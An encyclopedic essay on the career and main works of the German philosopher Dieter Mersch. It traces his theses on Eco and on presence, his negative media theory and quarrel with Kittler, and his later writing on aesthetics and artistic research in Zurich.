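# Dieter Mersch: career and main works, from mathematics to media philosophy

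## Studies in mathematics and philosophy, and the first books (to 2004)

Dieter Mersch (born in Cologne in 1951) is a German philosopher who writes about art, media, images and language. He held the chair of media theory at the University of Potsdam from 2004 to 2013. From 2013 to 2021 he was professor of aesthetics at the Zurich University of the Arts and directed its institute for theory. These dates come from Universität zu Köln's *Dieter Mersch*, a short profile that now lists him as emeritus. IxTheo's *Mersch, Dieter 1951-*, a library authority record, classes him as both philosopher and media scholar. Most of his work develops the idea that signs and works of art convey meanings but are also simply there, as sounds, surfaces and events, and that interpretation cannot fully capture this presence.

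He came to it by way of mathematics. Diaphanes' *Dieter Mersch*, his Zurich publisher's author page, has him studying mathematics and philosophy in Cologne, Bochum and Darmstadt. He also got an education outside the university. During his studies in the 1970s he moved in the Cologne art scene, he told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in November 2026, and he gradually came to think that neither the look of a work nor the taste of its viewers settles whether it is art. 自由時報's *AI真正危險不是超越人類 哲學家警告：人類文化恐走向平庸* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's summary of the interview, gives his example, Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square*. Anyone could have painted it, or so it seems. But a viewer who keeps looking starts to wonder whether this is a black square on a white ground or a white frame on a black one, and from there what a picture is at all. (The usual title has already picked one of the two.)

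Mersch told this anecdote half a century later, while making an argument about machine-made images, so it is weak evidence for what he thought at twenty-five. It does fit his 2002 books, where he wants to argue from what artists do and complains about philosophers who impose their concepts on pictures.

### Two theses in Darmstadt

Mersch received his doctorate in 1992, when he was about forty, but it is unclear where. *Dieter Mersch*, his author page at the journal figurationen, lists "PhD University of Cologne". The note to Mersch's *Dieter Mersch* (2020), a chapter in a collection on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, reads "1992 Promotion, 2000 Habilitation an der TU Darmstadt". *Promotion* is German for taking a doctorate, and "TU Darmstadt" may apply to both degrees or only to the habilitation.

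Mersch received his doctorate from the Technische Hochschule Darmstadt, now the city's technical university. The Japanese catalogue CiNii and the German National Library both list *Umberto Eco zur Einführung* (1993) as his doctoral thesis there. The attribution to Cologne is probably a mistake that arose because he studied in that city.

Mersch wrote his thesis on Umberto Eco, the Italian scholar best known for his novel *The Name of the Rose*. Eco worked in semiotics, the study of how signs such as words, road signs and advertisements come to stand for things, and by what rules. In *Eco's theorie van de reclamesemiotiek*, Baumann and Sahihi wrote that Eco had more or less become the field's figurehead. The Hamburg publisher Junius brought out Mersch's thesis as number 90 in a series of pocket introductions, an unusual format for a dissertation, at 246 small pages.

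In *The Open Work* (1962), Eco had treated modern works of art as deliberately unfinished, so that each reader or performer completes them differently and no interpretation is final. By 1990 he was worried about the licence this seemed to give interpreters. The review *Umberto Eco, The Limits of Interpretation* quotes his complaint, from the book of that name, that "the rights of the interpreters have been overstressed". Eco located the limits of interpretation in the rights of the text. By 2002 Mersch also had an answer to what stops interpretation, but he looked for it outside texts, in the bare presence of the thing being interpreted.

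He worked that answer out in his habilitation thesis of 2000. The habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate, usually based on a second large piece of research, that universities in German-speaking countries have traditionally required for a professorship. According to the German National Library, the thesis became *Was sich zeigt* ("What Shows Itself", 2002), a 457-page book subtitled "Materiality, Presence, Event". The library files it under "sign" and "philosophy". The Swedish union catalogue dates the book to 2000, apparently because a cataloguer carried over the year of the degree.

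In 2001, having recently written a thesis on presence and event, Mersch moved to Kiel to run the Forum of the Muthesius-Hochschule, a school of art and design. His post was called *Intendanz*, a word Germans otherwise use for the management of a theatre. The school, now called the Muthesius University of Fine Arts and Design, describes the Forum as an independent institution for interdisciplinary studies that dates from 1996 and organises symposia.

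### Saying and showing

*Ereignis und Aura* ("Event and Aura", 2002) appeared at about the same time as the thesis, *Was sich zeigt*, as a companion volume. In its foreword, Mersch explains that both books came out of one project on performance art, funded by the German Research Foundation. *Was sich zeigt* lays the philosophical foundations, and *Ereignis und Aura* applies them to art and perception.

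Both books criticize semiotics and hermeneutics (the theory of how people understand and interpret texts, works and actions). A hermeneutic philosopher asks what a painting means, while a semiotician asks what system of signs lets it mean anything. Mersch thinks both start too late, because the painting has already appeared to someone before either question comes up.

The vocabulary of showing goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, on whom Mersch had also published. Wittgenstein held in his *Tractatus* (1921) that a sentence shows its logical form but cannot state it, and that what can be shown cannot be said. He was writing about logic, whereas Mersch is writing about anything that can strike the senses. Stoellger (2019) argues that pictures show rather than speak, that they often show something, and that they show themselves even when they show nothing else.

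A listener understands a spoken "yes" because it is the same word whoever says it. The voice, whether hoarse, hurried or close to tears, is not part of the word, but the word cannot be spoken without one. Mersch calls this materiality. The "yes" also happens once and cannot be undone, and he calls this aspect event. He marks the difference between what something is and that it is with the Latin terms *quid* and *quod*, taken from scholastic philosophy. Someone woken by a noise at night knows that there was something before knowing what it was. Mersch claims that all perception has this layer, that it comes first, and that signs capture it only afterwards, if at all.

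*Ereignis und Aura* has a chapter on the American composer John Cage, whose *4′33″* is a good test of the idea. At the first performance, in Woodstock, New York, in August 1952, the pianist David Tudor sat at the piano, marked off three movements by closing and opening the keyboard lid, and played nothing. Cage later recalled wind outside during the first movement, rain on the roof during the second, and people talking or walking out during the third. A reader can learn from this description what *4′33″* is, and for some purposes it is more useful than having been there, since many in the audience didn't understand what was happening. But reading it can't replace the experience of sitting in that room with the rain and one's own impatience.

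For Mersch, the fact that the event was happening, to these people and just then, is not a detail that a fuller description could supply. An account could add the loudness of each raindrop and would still only describe what there was to hear.

### The quarrel with Derrida

The foreword's longest argument is with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, whom Mersch admires. Derrida started from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that a sign has its value only through its differences from other signs. He went further, arguing that if every sign depends on others that are absent, and can work only because it is repeatable, then nothing is ever purely present, and what looks like presence is already a trace of something else. Derrida also writes about the materiality of signs, but he treats it as a leftover that can be reached only indirectly, through the marks it leaves. Mersch begins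 from the leftover itself, as something people see and hear, and calls it a fullness, whereas Derrida finds a lack.

Mersch himself raises the obvious objection that anyone who points to something outside all signs uses a sign to do so. The supposed outside is then marked like everything else, and so counts as writing too. He calls this move "diagonal self-application", a term that seems to reflect his studies in mathematics. A diagonal argument, of the kind Georg Cantor and Kurt Gödel made famous, applies a list or a system of rules to itself to produce something it cannot accommodate. Mersch replies that the objection begs the question, because it shows that everything is writing only to someone who already accepts that marking comes before appearing.

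That seems right as far as it goes, but the same charge can be made against Mersch. His own evidence is perception, and Derrida disputes that perception ever delivers anything unmarked. Mersch appears to see this. He writes that the change of direction he wants cannot be justified, though it can be carried out, above all in the practice of the arts. This is a large concession for a philosopher. He gives no argument to a reader who sits through *4′33″* and notices only that the pianist isn't playing, and only invites that reader to listen again.

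The theologian Philipp Stoellger takes up a milder doubt, about how far apart saying and showing really are, in an essay for *Ein Album für Dieter Mersch* (2021), the farewell volume that Silvan Jeger, Katerina Krtilova, Katrin Stowasser and Irene Vögeli put together in Zurich. His example is *Key to the Laboratory of Doubt*, a 2006 work by the artist Carsten Höller, which consists of a silver key on a chain with a polished cylinder. The key is so distorted that it might be a surgical instrument, but its reflection in the cylinder's curved surface looks like an ordinary house key.

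Stoellger discusses keys at some length, including Saint Peter's and the bunch that a married woman wore in the Middle Ages as a sign of her rights in the house. These details are true, but he says they bring us no nearer to the object. He agrees with Mersch that no gradual path leads from showing to saying, but adds that the two are connected, because what shows itself provokes people into trying to say what they see. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile, provided the talk stays tentative and lets the object affect it. This view is more favorable to language than Mersch's usually sounds in 2002, and it better explains why Mersch went on to write so many books.

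### Aura, event and performance

The word "aura" in the title comes from the critic Walter Benjamin, who used it in the 1930s for the here and now of an original work, which photographs and prints of it lack. Bertolt Brecht thought this was mysticism. Mersch keeps the word but denies that it is mystical. For him, aura is an event as someone perceives it, the plain experience of something standing out and being there. He reinterprets beauty and the sublime, which philosophers from Edmund Burke to Hegel had treated as the great topics of aesthetics, as two kinds of auratic experience, beauty through form and the sublime through formlessness.

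His more historical thesis is about the 1960s. He argues that since Hegel at the latest, the theory of art had revolved around the finished work and related ideas such as form, originality and genius. Happenings, performance art and Fluxus, a loose international network of artists who staged short and often absurd actions, no longer fit that theory. These artists wanted to make something happen rather than make art about art, as the earlier avant-garde had done.

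Mersch defines actions by intention and events by its absence, so an event befalls people and nobody makes it. This is a difficulty for his theory because performances are planned. He answers that artists stage the conditions under which something unplanned can break through. *4′33″* fits this well, since Cage fixed the durations but did not plan the rain. It is less clear what would be unplanned in a tightly rehearsed piece, where everything that happens is what the artist meant to happen. Mersch would presumably say that even there, the fact *that* it happens escapes the plan. But that fact escapes every plan, including a painter's, so performance loses some of its special standing.

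The last study in the book draws an ethics from all this. Mersch says that a performance no longer has spectators, only participants, who share responsibility for what goes on. At Woodstock, for example, the people who walked out supplied part of the third movement. He treats Joseph Beuys and Cage as opposite extremes. Beuys made no division between art and politics and treated art as direct intervention in society, while Cage refused to intervene, or even to choose, and wanted people to pay attention. Mersch's own "ethics of responsivity" is also built on attention, which he links to obligation through a German pun: *Antwort* (answer) sits inside *Verantwortung* (responsibility). The pun nearly works in English, but it doesn't establish an obligation, because turning one's head at a noise is a response that puts nobody under one. The argument depends more on an idea he takes from the French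 philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, for whom the face of another person makes a claim on me before I have decided anything about it. It is unclear whether a sound such as rain on a roof can make that kind of claim.

*Ereignis und Aura* also outlines a media philosophy, an inquiry into what a medium is and how media shape what people can perceive, say and think. Mersch grants media great power, since they open up possibilities and order what appears. But every medium is made of some material, which limits it. The crackle on an old record, for example, briefly makes the listener hear the record instead of the song. Mersch thinks that people can reflect on a medium only because of such limits, that artists exploit them, and that the constant shortcomings of media drive what he calls a "rage of overwriting". He therefore concludes that the experience of art leaps out of its media rather than being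 a product of them. This was an unusual position for someone soon to become a professor of media theory, a post he took up at Potsdam in 2004.

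## Professor of media theory in Potsdam (2004–2013)

Mersch's chair covered media theory and media studies, and he took it up while the field was booming. The Russian reviewer Сосна, in *Теоретический авангард* ("The Theoretical Avant-Garde"), describes media theory as a marginal concern of a few researchers until the mid-1990s, when universities began to found chairs for it. By the middle of the next decade, about 45 German universities taught media studies, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia offered more than 50 different media degrees. Ambitions for the field had also grown, and some theorists expected it to succeed structuralism, the study of culture as systems of differences, as a common framework for the humanities. The review *Kunst als Organon der Medienphilosophie?* (2007) reports talk of a turn to media that would outdo philosophy's twentieth-century turn to language.

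Anyone in the field had to take a position on Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011), a literary scholar who asked which machines and institutions let people record, store and send anything. He held that these shape what people in a given period can think. In 1980 he edited the collection *Austreibung des Geistes aus den Geisteswissenschaften*, roughly "Driving the Spirit out of the Humanities" (the German word for the humanities literally means "sciences of the spirit"). In *Grammophon, Film, Typewriter* (1986) he wrote that circuits, not contents, count. He expected the computer to absorb all earlier media.

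Kittler and Mersch both thought that interpreters overlook the material side of culture. Kittler meant hardware, while Mersch meant whatever in a voice, picture or machine resists the use people make of it.

### A textbook with a thesis

Mersch set out his position in *Medientheorien zur Einführung* ("Introduction to Media Theories", 2006), a 250-page survey for Junius, which had also published his book on Eco. About a quarter of it covers the period before media theory existed. Aristotle thought that something must lie between the eye and the thing it sees, and the Latin translations of his theory of perception gave Europe the word "medium". Until the eighteenth century, the word mostly meant a rather vague material of this sort. Then research on magnetism, electricity and gravity led people to think of media as bodiless, and in the nineteenth century philosophers of language adopted the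 idea.

Mersch uses this history to argue against theorists who take technology or language as the model of a medium. In his view, they have forgotten that the concept began with perception.

The rest of the book runs from early film theory, through Walter Benjamin and Theodor Adorno, to Marshall McLuhan and the Canadian school. It then gives about twenty pages each to five more recent thinkers, including Kittler. Сосна praises the portraits as concise and accurate, and notes that most end with a mild criticism: Vilém Flusser is too utopian, Jean Baudrillard exaggerates, and Paul Virilio makes too much of war.

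The review *Kunst als Organon der Medienphilosophie?* takes the book's guiding question to be whether anyone can say what makes something a medium without assuming a "media a priori". An a priori is a condition already in place before any experience, as space and time were for Immanuel Kant. Mersch (2013) rejects the assumption in *Tertium datur*, an English version of an essay from 2008. He argues that media help to produce what they convey but do not produce all of it. If they did, every thought about media would also be their product, and nobody could have discovered them.

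This counts against the strongest version of the thesis. Someone could still hold that media shape all thinking to some degree, and that people notice this by comparing one medium with another, such as a manuscript with a printed book.

### "Meta / Dia"

In *Meta / Dia*, an essay for a Weimar journal, Mersch (2010) challenged Kittler directly. He begins with the problem of locating a medium. Mathematicians write *aRb* for a relation *R* between two things, and they know what *a* and *b* are before they relate them. With a medium, he argues, *a*, *R* and *b* are all unknown, because the medium has already shaped the two things when we encounter them, and we can find the medium only in what it has shaped. In language, for instance, the medium might be sentence structure, rhetoric, writing or the whole situation in which people talk. Choosing one neglects the others, but if we accept them all,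 we have to conclude that the medium of language is language.

He then turns to a famous remark by Friedrich Nietzsche, who was struggling with a typewriter in February 1882 when he wrote to the composer Heinrich Köselitz that our writing tools work with us on our thoughts. (Köselitz had said much the same about pens and paper a few days earlier.) Mersch asks what "with" means here. For Kittler, the keyboard breaks language into separate letters and imposes that order on the thoughts. Mersch thinks this skips some weaker possibilities. Nietzsche needed some tool to write, but that doesn't tell us how the tool affected his thinking, and to say that it generated his thoughts overstates its power.

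Kittler's case also relied on a comparison between language and computing. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan had related the presence and absence of signs to the ones and zeros of binary arithmetic, and Kittler treated the two pairs as identical. Mersch objects that Kittler compared the units and ignored what happens to them. The Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a procedure that follows fixed rules step by step. It treats a repeated symbol as the same symbol, whereas repeating a word in language changes its meaning. When Mark Antony in *Julius Caesar* keeps calling Brutus an honourable man, the crowd soon takes him to mean the opposite.

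Mersch sums this up as the difference between a rule and a figure of speech. He would later complain that media studies overlooks the mathematics beneath computing, and here he already uses it against a colleague. But his argument has a gap, because a rule can take account of how often a phrase has come up and who is listening, so the fact that the symbol stays the same proves little. Mersch also needs the claim that no set of computable rules could cover all such shifts, which he asserts in this essay without proof.

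Mersch then turns to the two approaches in the title. The first, "meta", treats a medium as a carrier across a gap. He finds it in Benjamin's thoughts on translation and in the work of the media theorist Christoph Tholen, who starts from the Greek *metapherein*, "to carry over", the source of the word "metaphor". Mersch agrees with Tholen, against Kittler, that language comes before machines. The image behind "meta" is a ferryman rowing to the island of the dead, but Mersch objects that the approach names a leap without explaining how anyone gets across. Calling a translation from German into English a transfer, for example, doesn't explain how the translator does it, and the medium becomes a black box. Mersch also sees some theology in this approach. Another media theorist, Jochen Hörisch, had proposed transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood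 of Christ, as a model for media.

The second approach takes its name from *dia*, Greek for "through". It is flatter and more modest, since it concerns the materials and practices through which one thing becomes another. Albrecht Dürer translated "perspective" as *Durchsehung*, a seeing-through, and a picture in perspective becomes visible through a geometrical construction that someone has to carry out with ruler and string.

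Mersch also borrows from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who separated what people do *in* saying something, such as promising, from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as alarming someone. Mersch's own example is an offer of help that wounds the recipient because it implies that the helper is superior. The politeness conveys the superiority through the way someone used the offer on that occasion, without a separate object serving as the medium. The second approach lets a researcher study uses and their effects, including uses that go against a tool's purpose. Mersch expects it to produce case studies rather than a general theory.

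At the end, Mersch returns to the typewriter. A beginner who struggles with every key may write tersely, like the early Greek philosophers, while a fast typist can produce endless chains of text, and others have sent pictures by teleprinter. The machine allows all of this, so the keyboard alone doesn't determine the thought. I think this argument succeeds only narrowly. Kittler's admirers might object that Nietzsche's machine, a Danish "writing ball", printed only capitals, and no inventive use could have produced a lowercase letter. Mersch grants that machines encourage some uses, but he says less about the ones they rule out.

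### Media that disappear

Mersch calls his position negative media theory. A medium makes something else appear and drops out of view while doing so. Someone absorbed in a novel, for example, follows the heroine and forgets the ink. He concludes that theorists cannot define media directly and must instead say what media are not, or examine them when they work badly. His model is again Wittgenstein's distinction between saying and showing.

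Others were working on similar ideas. In *Die Frage nach dem Medium als die Frage nach der Vermittlung*, Wirth draws on an essay on disturbance and transparency by the linguist Ludwig Jäger to discuss failed transmissions. Jäger's essay had appeared in the same 2004 collection as Mersch's first outline of the negative theory. Martin Heidegger had already remarked in 1927 that a carpenter notices the hammer when it breaks.

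Mersch adds the role of art. His favourite example is anamorphosis, the distortion of an image so that it looks right only from an extreme angle. In Hans Holbein's *The Ambassadors* (1533), a smear across the floor between two men becomes a skull when seen from the side. Viewers can see either the men or the skull properly, but not both at once, and so notice that the picture depends on where they stand. Mersch uses "looking from the side" to describe his own method.

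A scratched record supports Mersch's view well. If the needle keeps jumping back one turn, the singer repeats the same scrap of a line every 1.8 seconds, the time an LP takes to go round once. The listener learns that the song is stored in a spiral groove, which can't be heard on an undamaged copy. Steady crackle is a weaker example because people stop hearing it after a while. Producers also now add crackle to digital recordings to make them sound old, which makes the disturbance part of the message.

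Blurred photographs are a harder case for Mersch. Viewers see the streaks behind a racing car as a sign of its speed, and few of them think about the shutter. Someone who finds an out-of-focus holiday snap usually blames the photographer and throws it away. Mersch discusses a more promising blur in *Presents* (1981), a film by the Canadian artist Michael Snow. The film opens with a distorted image that slowly stretches, to a tense sound, into a slightly unfocused picture of a naked woman in a room. For a long time viewers don't know what they are looking at, so they watch a picture being made. Unlike the holiday photographer, Snow arranged the blur and made people wait.

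Disturbance is therefore not enough, and Mersch admits that even art cannot guarantee the effect. He even writes that media theory has more to learn from art than art from media theory. The title of the 2007 review, "Art as the Organon of Media Philosophy?", fits this problem, since an organon is an instrument of knowledge. An optician might object that nobody needs Snow to understand blur, since focal length, aperture and distance are enough to calculate it. Mersch partly answers this in "Meta / Dia", where he argues that film as a medium is not just the film stock, the camerawork, the editing or the industry. A complete account of the lens would therefore still leave most of it out. This is fair, but it makes the optician's knowledge incomplete, not useless, and Mersch gives that knowledge too little room.

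Schaub (2012) raises a different objection, about Mersch's treatment of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. For Luhmann, a medium consists of loosely connected elements, and a form appears when some of them connect tightly, as grains of sand do in a footprint. Schaub describes Mersch's reading as an attempt to overwrite Luhmann with two ideas, that media constitute experience and that they withdraw from view. Schaub has a point, since Mersch had written in 2010 that Luhmann's account was somewhat like his own, because in it a medium shows itself only through its forms. But Mersch had also given a reason for going further than Luhmann. He argued that what counts as an element already depends on how one looks, and cited Wittgenstein's question of whether the simple parts of a chair are pieces of wood, molecules or atoms.

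The second major work of 2010, *Posthermeneutik*, treats media as one instance of Mersch's wider claim about signs. Its title is his term for something he had called for in 2002, attention to what interpretation does not exhaust. The book covers the withdrawal of media, Heidegger on the work of art, and speech act theory, with a long discussion of Austin and his American successor John Searle. Twenty years earlier, the American Germanist David Wellbery had used the word "post-hermeneutic" for Kittler's criticism. Kittler wanted to replace interpretation with the study of machines, whereas Mersch wanted interpreters to notice the limits of interpretation.

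### Pictures, maps and eye movements

From April 2011 Mersch also led a doctoral programme at Potsdam, "Visibility and Visual Production: Hybrid Forms of Iconic Knowledge", which the German Research Foundation funded until 2015. Rymarowicz's *Graduiertenkolleg Sichtbarkeit und Sichtbarmachung*, the call for applications of December 2010, offered twelve doctoral and two postdoctoral grants. The professors came from philosophy, art history and literature, as well as cartography, computer science, physics and the psychology of perception. Applicants from the sciences could propose, for example, simulations for climate research or measurements of how people's eyes move over a picture or a literary text.

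The official record, DFG's *Visibility and Visual Production*, lists four questions:

- what visual media can and cannot express
- how seeing relates to language and argument
- what a picture can contribute to an argument, and where its limits lie
- how images steer attention

The first and third are close to Mersch's own work. The fourth is partly a matter for experiment, which his books had mostly not covered. According to *Sichtbarmachen*, a ZfL event programme, the group wanted to know how making something visible, in a diagram or a scan, helps to produce knowledge, and had little interest in continuing the familiar talk of a flood of images. One result was *Sichtbarkeiten 1: Erscheinen* ("Visibilities 1: Appearing", 2013), which Mersch edited with Mira Fliescher and Fabian Goppelsröder, a postdoctoral researcher in the programme.

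On his Zurich publisher's page, Mersch lists visiting professorships in Chicago, Budapest and Lucerne, and fellowships at the IKKM, a research institute for media philosophy in Weimar, and at the Zurich University of the Arts (ZHdK). His page at figurationen also lists Vienna and São Paulo and identifies the Budapest university as Corvinus. Neither page dates these stays. When he moved permanently to the ZHdK in 2013, he kept a visiting professorship at Potsdam. He also remained spokesperson of the doctoral programme until September 2014, when the cartographer Hartmut Asche took over.

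## Aesthetics and artistic research in Zurich (2013–2021)

In 2013 Mersch moved from a university to an art school, the ZHdK, where his colleagues included painters, musicians and actors. He already thought that media theorists should learn from artists. He was both professor of aesthetics ("aesthetic theory" in some biographies) and head of a research institute there.

The institute's official German name was Institut für Theorie, which appears in the school's annual research report, ZHdK's *Forschungsbericht 2019*. Its English name varied. The institute's own page, ZHdK's *About us*, has "Institute for Critical Theory" in the menu and "Institute for Theory" as the heading, so biographies that use either name refer to the same institute. It worked on aesthetics in general, including what kind of knowledge the arts produce. Its work was not limited to the critical theory of the Frankfurt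 School around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, which the word "critical" suggests, although Mersch often cites Adorno.

The institute was small, spending 887,000 Swiss francs in 2019, of which 336,000 came from outside funders. It shared a doctoral programme with the University of Zurich and ETH, the city's technical university. Seven of the programme's twenty doctoral candidates belonged to the ZHdK.

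ZHdK closed the institute at the end of December 2019, while reorganising the whole department, although biographies usually give 2021 as the end of Mersch's directorship. Only his professorship ran until 2021. The institute's field of research continued as the Research Focus in Aesthetics, which he also headed. *Highlights Aesthetics*, a ZHdK page on the school's research in 2020, already lists him as "former head", without giving a date. The philosopher Judith Siegmund later held the position.

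Mersch was also president of the German Society for Aesthetics from 2018 to 2021, according to a biography on the events site Rausgegangen. The society has around 400 members and holds a national congress every three years, according to HfG Offenbach's *Deutsche Gesellschaft für Ästhetik*. Juliane Rebentisch was president before him, and Emmanuel Alloa has held the office since. Some undated author pages still list Mersch as president, including one that also lists him as emeritus. At the July 2021 congress, on aesthetics and knowledge, he chaired a forum on improvisation. He also continued to work on media philosophy, his subject at Potsdam, as co-editor of an international yearbook that reached its sixth volume in 2020.

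### Thinking in paint

Mersch's main book of these years is *Epistemologien des Ästhetischen* (2015), published in English the same year under the title *Epistemologies of Aesthetics*. In this work on epistemology, the theory of knowledge, Mersch claims that artists think in and through their materials, and that the language of science cannot replace this thinking.

Mersch wrote the book during a long argument about artistic research, meaning art that universities and funders recognise as a way of producing knowledge. In the opening chapter, *Research in the Realm of Aesthetics*, he finds it odd that the idea causes such a fuss. Philosophers have connected art with knowledge since Alexander Baumgarten founded aesthetics as a discipline in the eighteenth century. Mersch's example is Paul Cézanne, whose painting the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described as research and as a kind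 of "mute 'thinking'".

Merleau-Ponty's essay "Cézanne's Doubt" (1945) gives a better idea of what this could mean. In a portrait of Cézanne's wife, the wallpaper border behind her is at a different height on each side of her. Merleau-Ponty pointed out that a straight line looks broken when it passes behind a wide strip, so Cézanne had painted the border as people see it, even though they know it is straight.

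The example is awkward for Mersch, because psychologists had described the same illusion in plain words in the nineteenth century. If that were all Cézanne discovered, science could replace his painting after all. Mersch has to say that the painter's knowledge includes more than the illusion, such as how this particular break relates to the colours and the weight of the figure.

He and four colleagues explained the reason more fully in 2020. The sentence "the wall is red" attributes a property to a thing and is either true or false. When a painter puts red next to green, viewers notice how each colour changes the other, though the painter has asserted nothing. Adorno called this sort of connection a "synthesis without judgment". It can't be false in the way a sentence can, so a list of true sentences about the painting would leave it out.

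Mersch also rejects the popular comparison of the artist's studio to a laboratory. Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of biology, used the term "experimental system" for the arrangement of instruments, materials and notes with which scientists investigate something they don't yet understand. Mersch grants that artists experiment, but he thinks they falter and start again too erratically for their work to count as such a system. He prefers the art historian James Elkins's comparison of the studio to an alchemist's kitchen. The contrast is weaker than Mersch suggests, since Rheinberger valued experimental systems largely because they produce surprises.

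In an essay for the journal *Artnodes*, Mersch (2017) distinguished art from science more sharply. He wrote that scientists pursue a goal and want to establish truths, while artists search without being bound to reach a result. He added that art "obviously" works with neither concepts nor propositions. But Joseph Kosuth's *One and Three Chairs* (1965) consists of a chair, a photograph of it and a dictionary definition of "chair", and a definition is conceptual. Mersch could answer that Kosuth uses the definition to make viewers wonder which of the three is the chair, not to define anything. That is a good answer, but it means that art does work with concepts, in its own way.

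The Czech review *Materiální události myšlení* (2021) connects the book with Mersch's negative media theory from Potsdam, where he said that artists make people notice a medium they otherwise overlook. In Zurich he made the stronger claim that what people notice in this way is knowledge, which needs some account of how they could get it wrong.

### A defence against the advocates

Mersch wrote *Manifesto of Artistic Research: A Defense Against Its Advocates* (2020) with Silvia Henke, Nicolaj van der Meulen, Thomas Strässle and Jörg Wiesel. The book contains fifteen theses and a series of collages by the artist Sabine Hertig.

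Henke and colleagues begin with the Bologna reform of 1999, when European governments agreed to align their higher education systems and art schools came under pressure to look more like universities. Without this reform, they write, artistic research would hardly exist. Its advocates then sought respect by copying the universities, with doctoral programmes, research questions and measurable output. Henke and colleagues argue that this made artistic research a junior partner of the sciences, in a competition it cannot win and shouldn't have entered.

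Much of the book lists complaints about these advocates. They borrow words such as "laboratory" and survey methods from sociology, and they quote Gilles Deleuze or Donna Haraway without really reading them. Some fill exhibitions with so much information that visitors need a panel discussion to understand it. Others think that attacking the universities is enough to make their work research. The second thesis adds that the field is no playground for failed academics or failed artists.

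The authors defend a kind of inquiry that starts from perception. They describe research as finding, often by accident, and a grant form that asks for the hypothesis, the method and the expected results has little room for accidents. (The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the project behind the manifesto. ZHdK gives the sum as 522,819 francs.)

Their best argument concerns tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skills that people have but can't put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Many advocates say that artists have this kind of knowledge. Henke and colleagues object that this makes artists sound unable to explain themselves, when they are perfectly articulate in lines and notes. Someone who draws a line has already made the knowledge explicit as that line, and a composer who answers one note with another has set out the contrast for anyone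 to hear.

The most substantial reply came from Erlend Hovland, who trained as a conductor and teaches at the Norwegian Academy of Music. In *Death in Bologna*, Hovland calls the manifesto a must-read and agrees that artistic research has taken over too much from the universities. But he finds that the manifesto uses the term "artistic research" inconsistently. It says that politics brought artistic research into being, and later that artistic research is squandering its "original potential", which leaves it unclear what potential existed before politics created it.

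They could answer that artists were doing research long before anyone called it that, as their examples suggest. One is Jean Tinguely, who built elaborate machines that served no purpose and died in 1991, before the field had properly begun. Hovland pointed out that if artistic research is what good artists have always done, nobody disputes it and nothing about it is new. They do write that art and artistic research are related but not identical, and that research should intervene in science and everyday life, but they illustrate such research almost entirely with works of art.

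Hovland also accuses them of playing an "authority game" by claiming the right to define a field they seem to dislike, and he concludes that they have written a manifesto against artistic research. His criticism has some force, because their first complaint is that the people who run research at art schools come from universities and have high academic qualifications. Mersch himself fit that description, since he had a doctorate and a habilitation and ran a research institute at an art school.

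### Whether anyone can check it

According to the manifesto, works of art can be thoughts without anyone having to explain them. Hovland takes this to mean that artistic research consists of inarticulate thoughts. This reading is unfair to the passage about the drawn line, but it raises an older worry. If nobody can state what an artist has found out, it seems that nobody can check it either. In *Art, Research, Philosophy*, a book-length study of the field, Cazeaux similarly asks how something subjective can become objective.

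Henke and colleagues argue that aesthetic thinking has only one standard, "the evidence of a moment". "Evidence" here probably translates the German *Evidenz*, which means that something is plain to see, not that it has been proved. They call such evidence unassailable up to a point, because people either see something or remain silent.

This is the weakest part of their case, since people are often wrong about what they plainly see. A visitor to the Cézannes' sitting room would have seen a break in the wallpaper border, but a ruler would have shown that there wasn't one.

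But the objection also goes too far, because people check many things without stating them. A violin teacher hears a pupil play a phrase too flatly, takes the violin and plays it properly. The pupil tries again and may fail, and everyone in the room can hear whether it is better, even though neither teacher nor pupil could write down the difference. The manifesto contains the beginnings of an account of this kind of checking. According to the manifesto, the precision of a work depends on how consciously the artist has related its parts, and other people can test this by asking what would happen if one part were different.

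To use this defence, Mersch would have to give up the idea that what someone sees in a moment cannot be disputed, and accept something like criteria, which he and his co-authors say are of no use here. Neither concession seems a great loss. Mersch's own institute had doctoral candidates, and an examiner who sees nothing in a candidate's installation can hardly remain silent.

One of the manifesto's examples, Jochen Gerz's "invisible" memorials beneath cobblestones, shows how much language can matter. The best known is in Saarbrücken, where in 1990 Gerz and a group of students began secretly taking stones from the square in front of the castle, once the local Gestapo headquarters. They engraved the stones with the names of Jewish cemeteries in Germany and put them back face down. By 1993 there were 2,146 of these stones.

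Henke and colleagues say that works like this show something that nobody could otherwise assert, and that language doesn't need to certify what is shown. But someone who crosses the square without having heard of the memorial sees only paving. Visitors have to be told about the stones, though they could check what they hear by lifting one. Mersch would say that reading about the stones is still different from standing on them, as reading about *4′33″* is different from sitting through it. That is surely right, but here the experience depends on the words. The memorial fits Stoellger's view, that showing and saying need each other, better than it fits the manifesto.

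In *Against Practice*, Rylander and Jalhed (2026) suspect that the first theorists of artistic research responded to a crisis in the arts too early, and mostly by defending practice. They favour creative frameworks of ideas, styles and formats over a catalogue of individual artists' works. Mersch and his co-authors had insisted instead that each piece of aesthetic research is singular and can be judged only case by case. Frameworks would be easier to compare and criticise, but they would lose much of the singularity Mersch wanted to protect.

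### "Hacking the Computable"

As president of the society, Mersch also helped to organise two smaller conferences to prepare for the 2021 congress. The first, in Berlin in September 2019, was about artistic research. The second, at the State University of Music and Performing Arts in Stuttgart from 16 to 18 January 2020, was about art and computing. Its call for papers, Krtilova's *Hacking the Computable* (2019), lists five organisers, including Alloa and Siegmund, who later took over two of his posts.

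The organisers asked whether creativity could be "computable", and what algorithms leave out. They noted that artificial intelligence was reaching into thought and creativity, supposedly the last areas exclusive to people, and suspected that the place of the human would be decided in the field of aesthetics. They invited papers on how artists might expose or undermine the mathematical treatment of people and society. They also asked for as much controversy as possible, although they had already taken a side in their subtitle, "On the Aesthetic Critique of Digital Rationality".

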